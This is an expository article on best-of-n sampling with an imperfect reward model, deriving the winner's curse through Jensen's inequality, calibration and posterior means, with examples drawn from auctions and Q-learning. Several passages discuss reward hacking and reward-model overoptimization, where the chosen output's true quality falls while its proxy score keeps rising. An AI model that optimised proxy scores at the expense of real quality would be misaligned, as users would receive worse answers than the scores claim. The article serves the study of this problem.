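# Best-of-n selection with a noisy reward model: when Jensen's inequality predicts overestimation of the chosen output

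## Best-of-n selection, reward models and Jensen's inequality

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. The system draws n responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, a developer generates and scores responses in the same way, then trains the model on the highest-scoring ones. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query, often use related techniques. Best-of-n sampling is simple, but it can compete with much more complex methods. In WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, OpenAI found that the best of 64 samples beat a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning.

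Best-of-n selection relies on a score that only approximates the quality of a response. The highest-scoring response may be excellent, or it may be a mediocre one that the reward model overrated. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe this as a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated what the item is worth. The usual mathematical explanation uses Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages and convex functions.

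### How a reward model learns to score

The second model is a reward model. A developer usually builds one by attaching a small output layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. The developer then trains it on comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. People often find this easier, and do it more reliably, than rating a response on an absolute scale.

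The Bradley–Terry model links these comparisons to scores. If responses A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise the average of −log P over all pairs, which makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The value of −log P is 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by two points and 2.13 for one that it ranks wrongly by two points.

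The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measure. The labels are also imperfect because annotators disagree and make mistakes. Lambert also points out that the preferred response in a pair is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so a standard reward model gives the same response the same score every time. Any "noise" in that score is therefore a fixed error, which scoring the response again and averaging the results will not reduce.

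### Score, true reward and shortfall

Fix one prompt. The reference policy is the language model that generates the candidates, and the budget n is the number of candidates it generates. Candidate i has a proxy score S_i, the number from the reward model, and a true reward R_i, the quality that the score is meant to measure. Let k be the index of the candidate with the highest proxy score. Then:

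- The selected value is V_n = E[R_k], the expected true reward of the chosen response.
- The shortfall is D_n = E[S_k] − E[R_k], the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true reward on average.
- The selection regret is E[max R_i] − E[R_k], the true reward lost by not choosing the best candidate in the pool.

Unless stated otherwise, these expectations average over the random draw of the n candidates and any randomness in the scoring. The shortfall is meaningful only if scores and true rewards share a scale, and training on comparisons alone does not ensure that they do.

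Selection can improve the chosen response even when its score is too high. D_n measures the error in the score and V_n measures the quality of the response itself, so D_n can be positive and growing while V_n is still rising. Reward hacking is the worse case, in which V_n falls as the budget grows even though the expected proxy score keeps rising. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed reward hacking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a small Llama model as the reference policy, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5% at a budget of 512.

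### Jensen's inequality and the maximum

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Jensen's inequality is the statement that, for a convex function φ and a random quantity X,

φ(E[X]) ≤ E[φ(X)].

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) illustrates Jensen's inequality with φ(x) = x² and an X that equals 0 or 2 with equal probability. The square of the average is 1, which is less than the average of the squares, 2.

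The maximum of a list of numbers is convex in the same sense. Take two lists, a and b, of equal length, and mix them entry by entry with weights λ and 1 − λ. Each entry of the mixture, λa_i + (1 − λ)b_i, is at most λ max(a) + (1 − λ) max(b), because no entry exceeds the maximum of its own list. That holds for the largest entry of the mixture as well, which is all that convexity requires. Jensen's inequality then gives

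E[max S_i] ≥ max E[S_i].

This result also has a shorter proof. The maximum is never smaller than any S_i, so its expectation is never smaller than any E[S_i]. Neither proof requires the scores to be independent or normally distributed. The difference between E[max_i S_i] and max_i E[S_i] is the Jensen gap.

The smallest example has two candidates, both with a true reward of 0. A separate fair coin flip gives each a score of +1 or −1, so each score is right on average. The maximum score is +1 in three of the four equally likely outcomes and −1 in the fourth, so the expected maximum is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Because the chosen candidate's true reward is always 0, the Jensen gap and the shortfall are both 0.5, and the regret is zero.

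If the first candidate's true reward is raised to 1 and the coins stay the same, its score is 2 or 0, and the other candidate's score is still +1 or −1. The second candidate wins only when its coin comes up high and the first candidate's comes up low, which happens one time in four. With the candidates fixed and expectations taken over the coins alone, the expected winning score is (2 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.25, and the winner's expected true reward is 0.75. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true reward by 0.5 on average. Selection still helps, because picking one of the two at random would give an expected true reward of only 0.5.

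This second case also separates the Jensen gap from the shortfall. The gap is 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, because the better candidate's expected score is 1. The regret is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the two add up to the shortfall. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the same identity for companies that run an A/B test, a randomised trial of competing versions of a product, and adopt the version with the best result. For a fixed pool whose scores are right on average,

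shortfall = Jensen gap + selection regret,

from which the standard overestimation result follows at once.

### How fast the maximum grows

For normally distributed scores, the size of the effect depends on the budget n through m_n, the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The value of m_n is 0.56 for n = 2, 0.85 for n = 3, 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Increasing the budget from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles m_n.

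An upper bound on m_n is √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm here and throughout. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the exponential function is convex, e^(t·m_n) is at most the expectation of e^(t·max) for any t > 0. That expectation is at most the sum of the n separate expectations, which is n·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m_n ≤ (log n)/t + t/2, and t = √(2 log n) minimizes the right-hand side. The bound is 2.15 at n = 10 and 3.72 at n = 1,000. It is loose at practical budgets, but the ratio of m_n to the bound approaches 1 as n grows.

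If all the candidates have the same true reward and the scoring errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the Jensen gap is σ·m_n, where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. The gap shrinks when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. Rawat simulated two options with σ = 1 and found a gap of 0.57 when they were equally good and about 0.20 when one was better by one unit. With σ = 0.25 and the same lead, the gap was 0.0009.

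True rewards usually vary between candidates, so part of the winning score reflects true reward. Suppose the score is the sum of true reward and error, which are independent standard normal variables. The scores have standard deviation √2, so the expected winning score is √2·m_n. By symmetry, reward and error each contribute half of it, so the winner's expected true reward V_n equals its expected overestimation D_n. Both are 1.09 at n = 10, 1.77 at n = 100 and 2.29 at n = 1,000, so a larger budget still improves the chosen response on average.

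### The top of the score distribution

For a general description it helps to replace each score by its quantile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If ties have zero probability, the quantiles of random responses are uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, build their derivation of the best-of-n distribution on this fact. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile,

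n·u^(n−1).

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the same expression applies to individual responses, so best-of-n multiplies the reference policy's probability of a response at score quantile u by n·u^(n−1). At n = 100, a response at the top becomes 100 times as likely, and one at the median is almost never selected. V_n is therefore a weighted average of the true reward at each score quantile, with the weight concentrating near u = 1 as n grows. A reward model could be accurate on 99% of responses and still select badly at n = 1,000 if its errors are in the top-scoring 1%, because nearly every selected response comes from that group.

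OpenAI uses a finite-sample version to estimate V_n with less computation than running best-of-n repeatedly. A researcher draws N responses once, with N at least n, measures the true reward of each, and considers every subset of size n. The response with rank i, counting from the lowest reward-model score, is selected from C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the sum of the true rewards weighted by these shares, and the same N responses can be used for every n up to N.

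The density also yields a measure of how far selection moves the output away from the reference policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the responses that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of each response's probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the reference policy. That ratio is n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u for the winner is −1/n, so the divergence is

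log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Budget n | Average quantile of the winner | Chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores | Divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 2.0% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 9.6% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 63.4% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 99.996% | 5.91 |

The divergence is measured in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms. It grows only logarithmically with n, so best-of-n applies modest pressure by this measure. OpenAI calculates that n would have to be about 60,000 to reach 10 nats, a level its reinforcement learning runs did reach.

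The formula is exact when no single score has positive probability. But a language model has a discrete set of outputs, and Beirami and colleagues proved that for such models the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is small when the pool is unlikely to contain repeats. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for δ = one in a billion and n = 1,000. Long free-form answers usually meet such a condition, but one-word answers often do not.

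### Four accounts of the shortfall

If the reward model is perfect, S_i = R_i for every response, so the winner's score equals its true reward and the shortfall is zero. Jensen's inequality still holds. Over fresh draws from the reference policy, all candidates have the same expected score, and the expected maximum is higher. For ten candidates with standard normal scores, this Jensen gap is 1.54, and it is the benefit of having ten responses to choose from. Convexity alone therefore cannot determine when the winner's score overstates its true reward, by how much, or whether a larger budget still improves the response. The answers depend on how the errors relate to the scores, and the literature offers four accounts.

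In the selection-on-noise account, each score is the true reward plus an error that averages zero, and choosing the maximum favours candidates with lucky errors. In the calibration account, the shortfall depends on whether a score equals the average true reward of the responses that receive it. In the normal model of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the shortfall is m_n times the spread of the scores times the share of their variance that comes from error. The tail account concerns the extremes, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. In the systematic-error account, the reward model overrates the same kinds of response every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026)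 constructs a case in which a wrongly specified model produces a large shortfall although the true outcomes contain no noise.

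## The case that selecting on noise always produces overestimation

The selection-on-noise argument assumes only that each candidate's score is right on average. The winner's expected score is then at least as high as its expected true reward, whatever the size or distribution of the errors, and even if errors on different responses are related. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed this for decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. A decision maker who follows that recommendation should expect to be disappointed, even when no individual estimate is biased.

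### The proof

We hold the n candidates fixed, so their true rewards R_1, …, R_n are constants. Each score is S_i = R_i + e_i, where the error e_i is random and has mean zero given the true rewards. The expectations below are over the errors alone. As before, k is the candidate with the highest score, and b is the candidate with the highest true reward. The errors affect k but not b.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a proof that needs only two comparisons:

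1. The winner has the highest score, so S_k ≥ S_b for every possible set of errors.
2. Taking expectations gives E[S_k] ≥ E[S_b]. Candidate b's score is right on average, so E[S_b] = R_b and therefore E[S_k] ≥ R_b.
3. No candidate has a true reward above R_b, so R_b ≥ R_k whichever candidate wins, and R_b ≥ E[R_k].

Together these give

E[S_k] ≥ max R_i ≥ E[R_k].

On average, then, the selected candidate's score is at least as high as the highest true reward in the pool, which may belong to a different candidate.

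Even if the score of any candidate picked in advance is right on average, the winner's score need not be, because the errors affect which candidate wins. Any given candidate is more likely to win when its own error is high. One reader of Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) was confused by this result for a long while because it seemed to break the ordinary rules for averaging. The reader's own answer was that the choice is itself a random variable.

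The identity from the previous section, shortfall = Jensen gap + selection regret, follows from adding and subtracting R_b:

S_k − R_k = (S_k − R_b) + (R_b − R_k).

R_b is the largest expected score, so the expectation of the first bracket is E[max S_i] − max E[S_i], the Jensen gap. The expectation of the second bracket is the selection regret.

Because R_b = E[S_b], the Jensen gap is also the average margin by which the winner outscores the truly best candidate. Neither the gap nor the shortfall can be negative, and the shortfall is zero only if a candidate with the best true reward always has the top score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the gap is zero if no error is larger than some bound B and the best candidate leads by more than 2B, since no combination of errors can then change the winner.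 Independent normal errors are unbounded, so they always make the shortfall positive when there are two or more candidates.

Like the general inequality for the maximum, this result does not require independent or normal errors. De la Pena and colleagues study a case in which dependence is unavoidable because a developer tests several models on the same validation questions and reports the best result. An unusual batch of questions can raise or lower several results at once, but the best result still overstates the chosen model's ability on average.

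Since the inequality holds for every fixed pool, it also holds after averaging over pools and prompts. Gelman describes the equivalent problem in a decision tree, where an analyst picks the better-looking of two options in each of several circumstances, then averages the winning estimates to value the whole tree. Each choice may be sensible, but the resulting value is too high. Similarly, averaging the winning proxy scores over 10,000 prompts instead of 100 gives a more stable number, but still an overestimate. The Jensen gap in this average has to be computed over the noise within each fixed pool, not over fresh draws of the candidates.

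### From oil leases to Q-learning

The argument began in the oil industry. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. Thaler (1988) recounts in *The Winner's Curse* that each company bid for a tract using its own experts' estimate. The highest bidder could therefore suffer the winner's curse even if the estimates were right on average. At Mobil, Oren and Williams (1975) built a formal model of such auctions in *On Competitive Bidding* and found that the effect holds much more generally.

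A company that wins an auction can lose money or make a smaller profit than it expected, and Thaler counts both as a winner's curse. Best-of-n involves no payment, so it corresponds to the second case. The chosen response can be good and still fall short of its score.

The winner can be too optimistic even when the estimates are too low on average. In an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson that Thaler describes, business students bid for jars of coins and other objects worth $8. Their average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. A general tendency to underestimate counteracts the effect of selection, but here the bidders' estimates varied enough for selection to outweigh it.

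Capital budgeting is closer to best-of-n than an auction is, because one firm estimates the value of many projects, whereas in an auction many firms estimate the value of one tract. Brown pointed out in 1974 that a firm that considers many projects and funds only a few should expect lower revenues than it projected, even if its projections were unbiased across all the projects. Harrison and March (1984) studied the same "postdecision surprise" in decisions generally. Thaler applies their result to academic hiring: the more candidates a department interviews, the better its new hire will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. V_n and D_n both rise with n. Smith and Winkler called the general effect the optimizer's curse.

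Researchers in reinforcement learning met the problem separately. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from trial and error which actions bring reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The estimates contain errors, so their maximum tends to be too high.

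Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main cause of learning failures. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), traced it to using the largest estimate in place of the largest expected value, and proposed evaluating the chosen action with a separate estimate. It is now usually called maximisation bias. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, derive it from Jensen's inequality in one line and cite Smith and Winkler as well as the work on auctions.

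Unlike best-of-n, where no later score depends on the winning one, Q-learning reuses its own overestimates, because the inflated value of one situation enters the target for the situations that lead to it. The two fields also tend to measure different quantities. Maximisation bias usually means the Jensen gap alone, which is how far the highest estimate exceeds the best option's true value. The optimizer's curse is the excess over the chosen option's true value, so it also includes the regret. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses a definition of overestimation closer to the optimizer's curse, because it compares Q with the true value of a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q.

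### How large is the effect?

Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, has three options that are all truly worth zero. The estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The expected value of the highest estimate is 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations, which is m_n for n = 3 from the previous section. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options.

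The expected shortfall is largest when all the true rewards are equal. The selected candidate's error can't exceed the largest error in the pool, so the expected shortfall is at most E[max e_i]. If the true rewards are equal, the candidate with the largest error is always selected, and the expected shortfall reaches this limit. For independent normal errors, the limit is σ·m_n.

Smith and Winkler also gave the three options different true values, −Δ, 0 and Δ, and simulated the choice for a range of Δ, keeping the standard deviation of the errors at one. The disappointment figures they printed in 2006 were wrong. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the mistake to an error in the simulation model. With true values one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

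The identity accounts for the difference. At a separation of one, the expected highest estimate is about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's true value of 1. The figure in the original paper was therefore the Jensen gap. It left out the regret, which is about 0.32. The decision maker picks the middle option about 22% of the time, losing one unit, and the worst option about 5% of the time, losing two. The regret is the difference between the original and corrected figures in the table.

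| Separation Δ | Original figure (the Jensen gap) | Selection regret | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 92% |

The gap shrinks quickly as the options move apart, but the regret first grows. At small separations, mistakes are common but each adds little regret. As the separation increases, each mistake adds more, and at first this outweighs the drop in frequency. The disappointment, which is the total of the gap and the regret, therefore falls slowly and is still 0.84 at a separation of 0.2.

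For two candidates with independent normal errors there is an exact formula. Only the difference between the two errors affects the choice, and this difference has a standard deviation of √2·σ. Averaging the winner's error over its distribution gives

shortfall = (σ/√π) · e^(−Δ²/(4σ²)),

where Δ is now the difference between the two true rewards. If Δ = σ = 1, the shortfall is 0.44, of which 0.20 is Jensen gap and 0.24 is regret. If Δ is four times σ, it is only about 0.01σ. A reward model that is accurate compared with the differences between candidates therefore produces very little overestimation by this route.

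### Unequal noise and shared errors

Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, give an upper bound on the Jensen gap that allows each candidate to have its own error variance:

Jensen gap ≤ √((n − 1)/n · sum of the n variances).

The bound holds whatever the shape of the distributions, so it can be loose. If ten candidates all have errors with standard deviation σ, the bound is 3σ, about twice the overestimation of 1.54σ that normal errors produce when the true rewards are equal.

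The bound also depends only on the total variance, but it matters a great deal which candidates have the errors. Suppose the ten candidates are equally good, nine of the scores are exact, and the tenth has a normal error with variance 10σ², so the total variance is the same as before. The gap is 1.26σ, somewhat smaller than with equal noise, but the candidate with the unreliable score now wins half the time instead of one time in ten.

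Selecting on noise can make the choice worse as well as the estimate. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, and their labels can be wrong by up to about 20. A random draw produced the labels 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 holds 15 fewer coins than its label states. Ten of those 15 are the gap between the label and the contents of the best box, and the other five are the loss from choosing the wrong box.

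Errors that candidates share have the opposite effect. Suppose that each error is the sum of a common part and an individual part, both normal, and that any two errors have correlation c, where c is between 0 and 1. The common part has variance cσ² and the individual parts have variance (1 − c)σ². The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it cannot affect which candidate wins, and its average is zero. Only the individual parts matter, and for equal true rewards the shortfall is

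σ · √(1 − c) · m_n.

With ten candidates, the expected overestimation is 1.54σ at c = 0, 1.09σ at c = 0.5 and 0.49σ at c = 0.9. It is zero if the errors are perfectly correlated (c = 1).

Correlation also improves the choice when true rewards differ. If Smith and Winkler's three options are one unit apart, with σ = 1 and an error correlation of 0.75, the part of each error that isn't shared has a standard deviation of 0.5. Neighboring options are therefore two of these standard deviations apart. By the corrected table, the chance of choosing the best option rises from 73% to 92%, and the shortfall drops from 0.54 to about 0.10 (half of 0.21).

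Negative correlation between the candidates' errors makes overestimation worse. In the earlier example of two worthless candidates with scores of +1 or −1, independent coin flips gave a shortfall of 0.5. If the coins always land on opposite sides, one candidate always scores +1 and the shortfall is 1.

A reward model's shared error might come from the prompt. For example, the model might overrate every answer to a certain medical question equally, which would not affect the choice between those answers. De la Pena and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every candidate leaves the Jensen gap unchanged. However, the amount by which the winner's true reward falls short of its score does change if the shared error does not average to zero. If a reward model gives every response five extra points, the same response wins, but its score is five points further above its true reward.

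### What is random when the reward model is fixed?

The main objection to this account is that a trained reward model is a fixed function. Once the candidates are fixed too, each error is a fixed number, and its average is zero only if the score is exactly right. The winner's score may then be too high or too low, and the theorem cannot be used to determine which. To apply the theorem, one has to specify what is random.

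In some systems the scoring is random. A developer may sample scores from a language model judge, so the same response gets a seven one time and an eight the next. The theorem then holds with the judge's long-run average score for each response in place of true reward. The winning score overstates the chosen response's long-run average, and it also overstates true reward if that average is correct. A standard reward model does not have this randomness.

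The randomness comes from training the reward model. With other annotators, other comparisons or another random seed, the same procedure would have produced a different model and different scores. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) explicitly takes this view of Q-learning, with the expectation in Jensen's inequality taken over the learned parameters. Overestimation does not require a random environment either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found it to be substantial in some Atari games, even though the games were deterministic.

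Under this interpretation, the theorem describes an average over retrained reward models, but a developer deploys only one of them. In the example of the two worthless candidates, the coin flips now represent the outcome of training. Of the four equally likely reward models, three give the winner a score of +1 and one gives it −1. The average overestimate is 0.5, although no single model has that error. If the developer happens to have trained the fourth model, it will underrate the winner by one point every time it scores this pair.

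The average over retrained models can become relevant again when one model is used on many prompts. Smith and Winkler similarly interpret expected disappointment as an average across many decisions. If the model's errors on different prompts are independent, its average shortfall over thousands of prompts will be close to the average over retrained models. But the errors may be related. Suppose that every prompt offers one short and one long answer, both worthless, and that one accident of training sets the score of all short answers and another sets the score of all long ones. One model in four will then underrate the winner on every prompt, however many prompts there are. The theorem also requires each response's score to be correct on average across retrained models. If annotators consistently prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, every retrained model will tend to learn that preference,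 and its effect will not average out.

The randomness can also come from the responses, with the reward model fixed and the candidates drawn from the reference policy. Among all the responses with a true reward of 3, the model will score some above 3 and some below. If those scores average 3, and the same holds at every other level of true reward, the proof applies to this particular model, provided we hold the candidates' true rewards fixed and let their texts vary. This version is the most useful for best-of-n because it concerns the model that the developer uses.

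The assumption that the reward model's errors average zero could be false. Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't guarantee that its scores are right on average at each level of true reward. A model with limited information about a response might reasonably give it a score close to the average for that prompt. Such a model would underrate the best responses and overrate the worst. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler argue that unbiasedness given the true values is the wrong condition for someone making a choice, who knows the estimates but not the true values. If each score were the best estimate of true reward given the available evidence, the winner's score would not be too high on average.

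## The case that the shortfall depends on calibration

The calibration account conditions on the scores, which are known when the choice is made, rather than on the true rewards. If responses that score 3 have an average true reward of 3, and likewise for every other score, the winner's score matches its true reward on average, however many responses are sampled. If the average true reward of responses that score 3 is only 2, a winner with that score falls short of it by 1 on average.

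### The shortfall in the normal model

For a fixed prompt, best-of-n selection draws n candidates independently from the reference policy. Their true rewards are normal with mean μ and variance τ², and each score is the true reward plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². Expectations now average over both the draw and the errors. The scores have variance s² = τ² + σ², and the reliability ρ = τ²/s² is the share of that variance that comes from true reward.

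The winner's expected score is μ + s·m_n, where m_n is again the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. Its expected true reward takes one more step. The quantity R − ρS has zero covariance with S, because τ² − ρs² = 0, and jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent. R − ρS therefore averages (1 − ρ)μ whatever the score, which gives

E[R | S = x] = μ + ρ(x − μ).

A response that scores one point above the mean is worth only ρ points above it on average. Because the candidates are independent, the other scores don't change this estimate, so it holds for the winner too. It follows that

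V_n = μ + ρ·s·m_n and D_n = (1 − ρ)·s·m_n.

With both variances equal to 1, ρ is 0.5 and the formulas give the same even split as in the first section. Measured from the mean, the winner of ten has an expected score of 2.18, of which 1.09 is true reward and 1.09 is shortfall. The best true reward among the ten averages 1.54. For a fixed pool, the Jensen gap therefore averages 2.18 − 1.54 = 0.64, and the selection regret averages 1.54 − 1.09 = 0.45.

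Jensen's inequality gives another number when applied to the whole draw. Every candidate has the same expected score before the draw, so the Jensen gap is the full 2.18. Half of this gap is the shortfall, and the other half is real improvement over a response picked at random. In this model, the shortfall is always 1 − ρ times the gap over fresh draws.

The table keeps the variance of true reward at 1 and changes only the variance of the error. The noisiest reward model gives its chosen output the highest score, but that output has the lowest true reward.

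| Error variance | Reliability | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* compares this split with data from a related problem. A language model writes four versions of an instruction, and the system picks the one that produces the most correct answers on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the paper reports that only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead over the average version remained on other questions, depending on the models and tasks. Across sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model's prediction of the remaining share was off by 0.064 on average. The prediction tended to be too high when a few versions were much worse than the rest.

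### The regression formula

The formula for E[R | S = x] also appears in work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a slightly more general version for a score that is the sum of true reward and independent noise e:

E[R | S = x] = E[R] + (x − E[R] − E[e]) · Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(e)) + ε.

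True reward has to be normal, and the noise has to be either normal or always within some δ of its mean. If the noise is normal, ε is zero and the formula is exact. If the noise is bounded, ε becomes negligible compared with the noise variance as δ shrinks to zero.

The bounded-noise version approximates the average true reward at a given score when errors are small. Suppose true reward is standard normal and the error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. At a score of 2, the formula gives an average true reward of 1.846, and the exact value is 1.848. At a score of 10, it gives 9.23, which is impossible because the error is at most 0.5, so the true reward must be at least 9.5.

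Gao and colleagues interpret the formula as dividing optimization pressure between true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. If this noise were the only error, average true reward would always rise with the score. Their experiments produced declines in true reward, so some of the errors must have been of another kind. Even independent noise can behave very differently at high scores if its distribution has heavier tails.

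### Why a calibrated score has no shortfall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, define the calibration curve as G(x) = E[R | S = x], the average true reward of responses with score x. In the normal model it is a straight line with slope ρ. For independent candidates drawn for one prompt, whatever the distributions, the winner's expected true reward is the average height of this curve at the winning score. Therefore

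D_n = E[S_k − G(S_k)],

where k is the winner. A calibrated score has G(x) = x, so the bracket is zero for every possible winner and D_n = 0 at every budget.

Jensen's inequality still holds for calibrated scores. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a problem are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the other half are wrong, with a true reward of 0. An automatic checker passes 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and scores a pass 1 and a fail 0. The average score and the average true reward over all answers are both 0.5. Ten samples almost always include a pass, so the expected score of the best one is 0.999. But only 80% of passing answers are correct, so its expected true reward is about 0.80, a shortfall of 0.20.

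If the checker scores a pass as 0.8 and a fail as 0.2, the choice is the same and the scores are calibrated. The winner's expected score is now 0.799, which equals its chance of being correct. The Jensen gap over fresh draws is 0.30, all of which is improvement over a random answer's 0.5 chance of being correct.

Calibration also rules out reward hacking, provided the score is calibrated for the prompt in question. The shortfall is then zero, so V_n equals the expected maximum score, which cannot fall when a candidate is added. Gui and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. V_n never falls as n grows if the calibration curve never decreases, even if the scores are far too high.

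A calibrated score can still be a poor guide to quality. For example, a reward model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every response to a prompt the same score, equal to the policy's average true reward on that prompt. The shortfall is then zero, but choosing by these scores amounts to choosing at random and has the same regret.

### Posterior means and the wrong prior

Smith and Winkler proposed using Bayes' rule to remove the optimizer's curse. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values chosen before seeing any estimates. The analyst then calculates each option's posterior mean, its expected true value given all the estimates, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean.

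*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, proves that the expected disappointment is zero when the estimates are posterior means. In best-of-n terms, let T_i = E[R_i | S_1, …, S_n] be the posterior mean of candidate i. The scores determine the winner k, so the winner's expected true reward given the scores is T_k. Averaging over the scores gives E[R_k] = E[T_k].

The proof uses only the fact that the scores determine the choice, so it also applies to a system that picks the second-best candidate or returns the winner only above some threshold. But if the errors only average zero given the truth, selection can still cause overestimation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers a change with a true effect of −1 and a standard normal measurement error. If a developer accepts the change only when the measured effect is positive, the accepted measurement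 overstates the true effect by 1.53 on average.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that the adjusted estimates still rest on assumptions about typical values and the size of the errors, so the adjustment may only hide old mistakes. The objection is correct about where the method can fail. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* presents the same difficulty as a puzzle. With a very wide prior, the posterior means are almost identical to the raw estimates, yet choosing by the posterior means is supposed to prevent disappointment, while choosing by the raw estimates is not. The explanation is that the guarantee holds only if the true values come from the assumed prior.

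In the worked example, the true rewards have variance 1. An analyst who assumes a variance of 4 will multiply each score's lead over the mean by 4/5 instead of 1/2. The highest-scoring of ten outputs then has an average adjusted score of 1.74 but an average true reward of 1.09, a shortfall of 0.65.

Changing the reference policy can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer calibrates the scores correctly for one policy, then switches to another with the same mean true reward but a smaller variance, 0.25. The reward model's errors are as large as before, so the reliability drops to 0.2. With the old multiplier of 0.5, the highest-scoring of ten responses gets a score of 0.86 but has a true reward of 0.34. Calibration therefore depends on the population of responses as well as the reward model.

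### Unbiased given the truth, or given the score?

Scores can be right on average in both accounts, but in different senses. In the selection-on-noise account, the average score among responses with the same true reward equals that reward (E[S | R] = R). In the calibration account, the average true reward among responses with the same score equals that score (E[R | S] = S).

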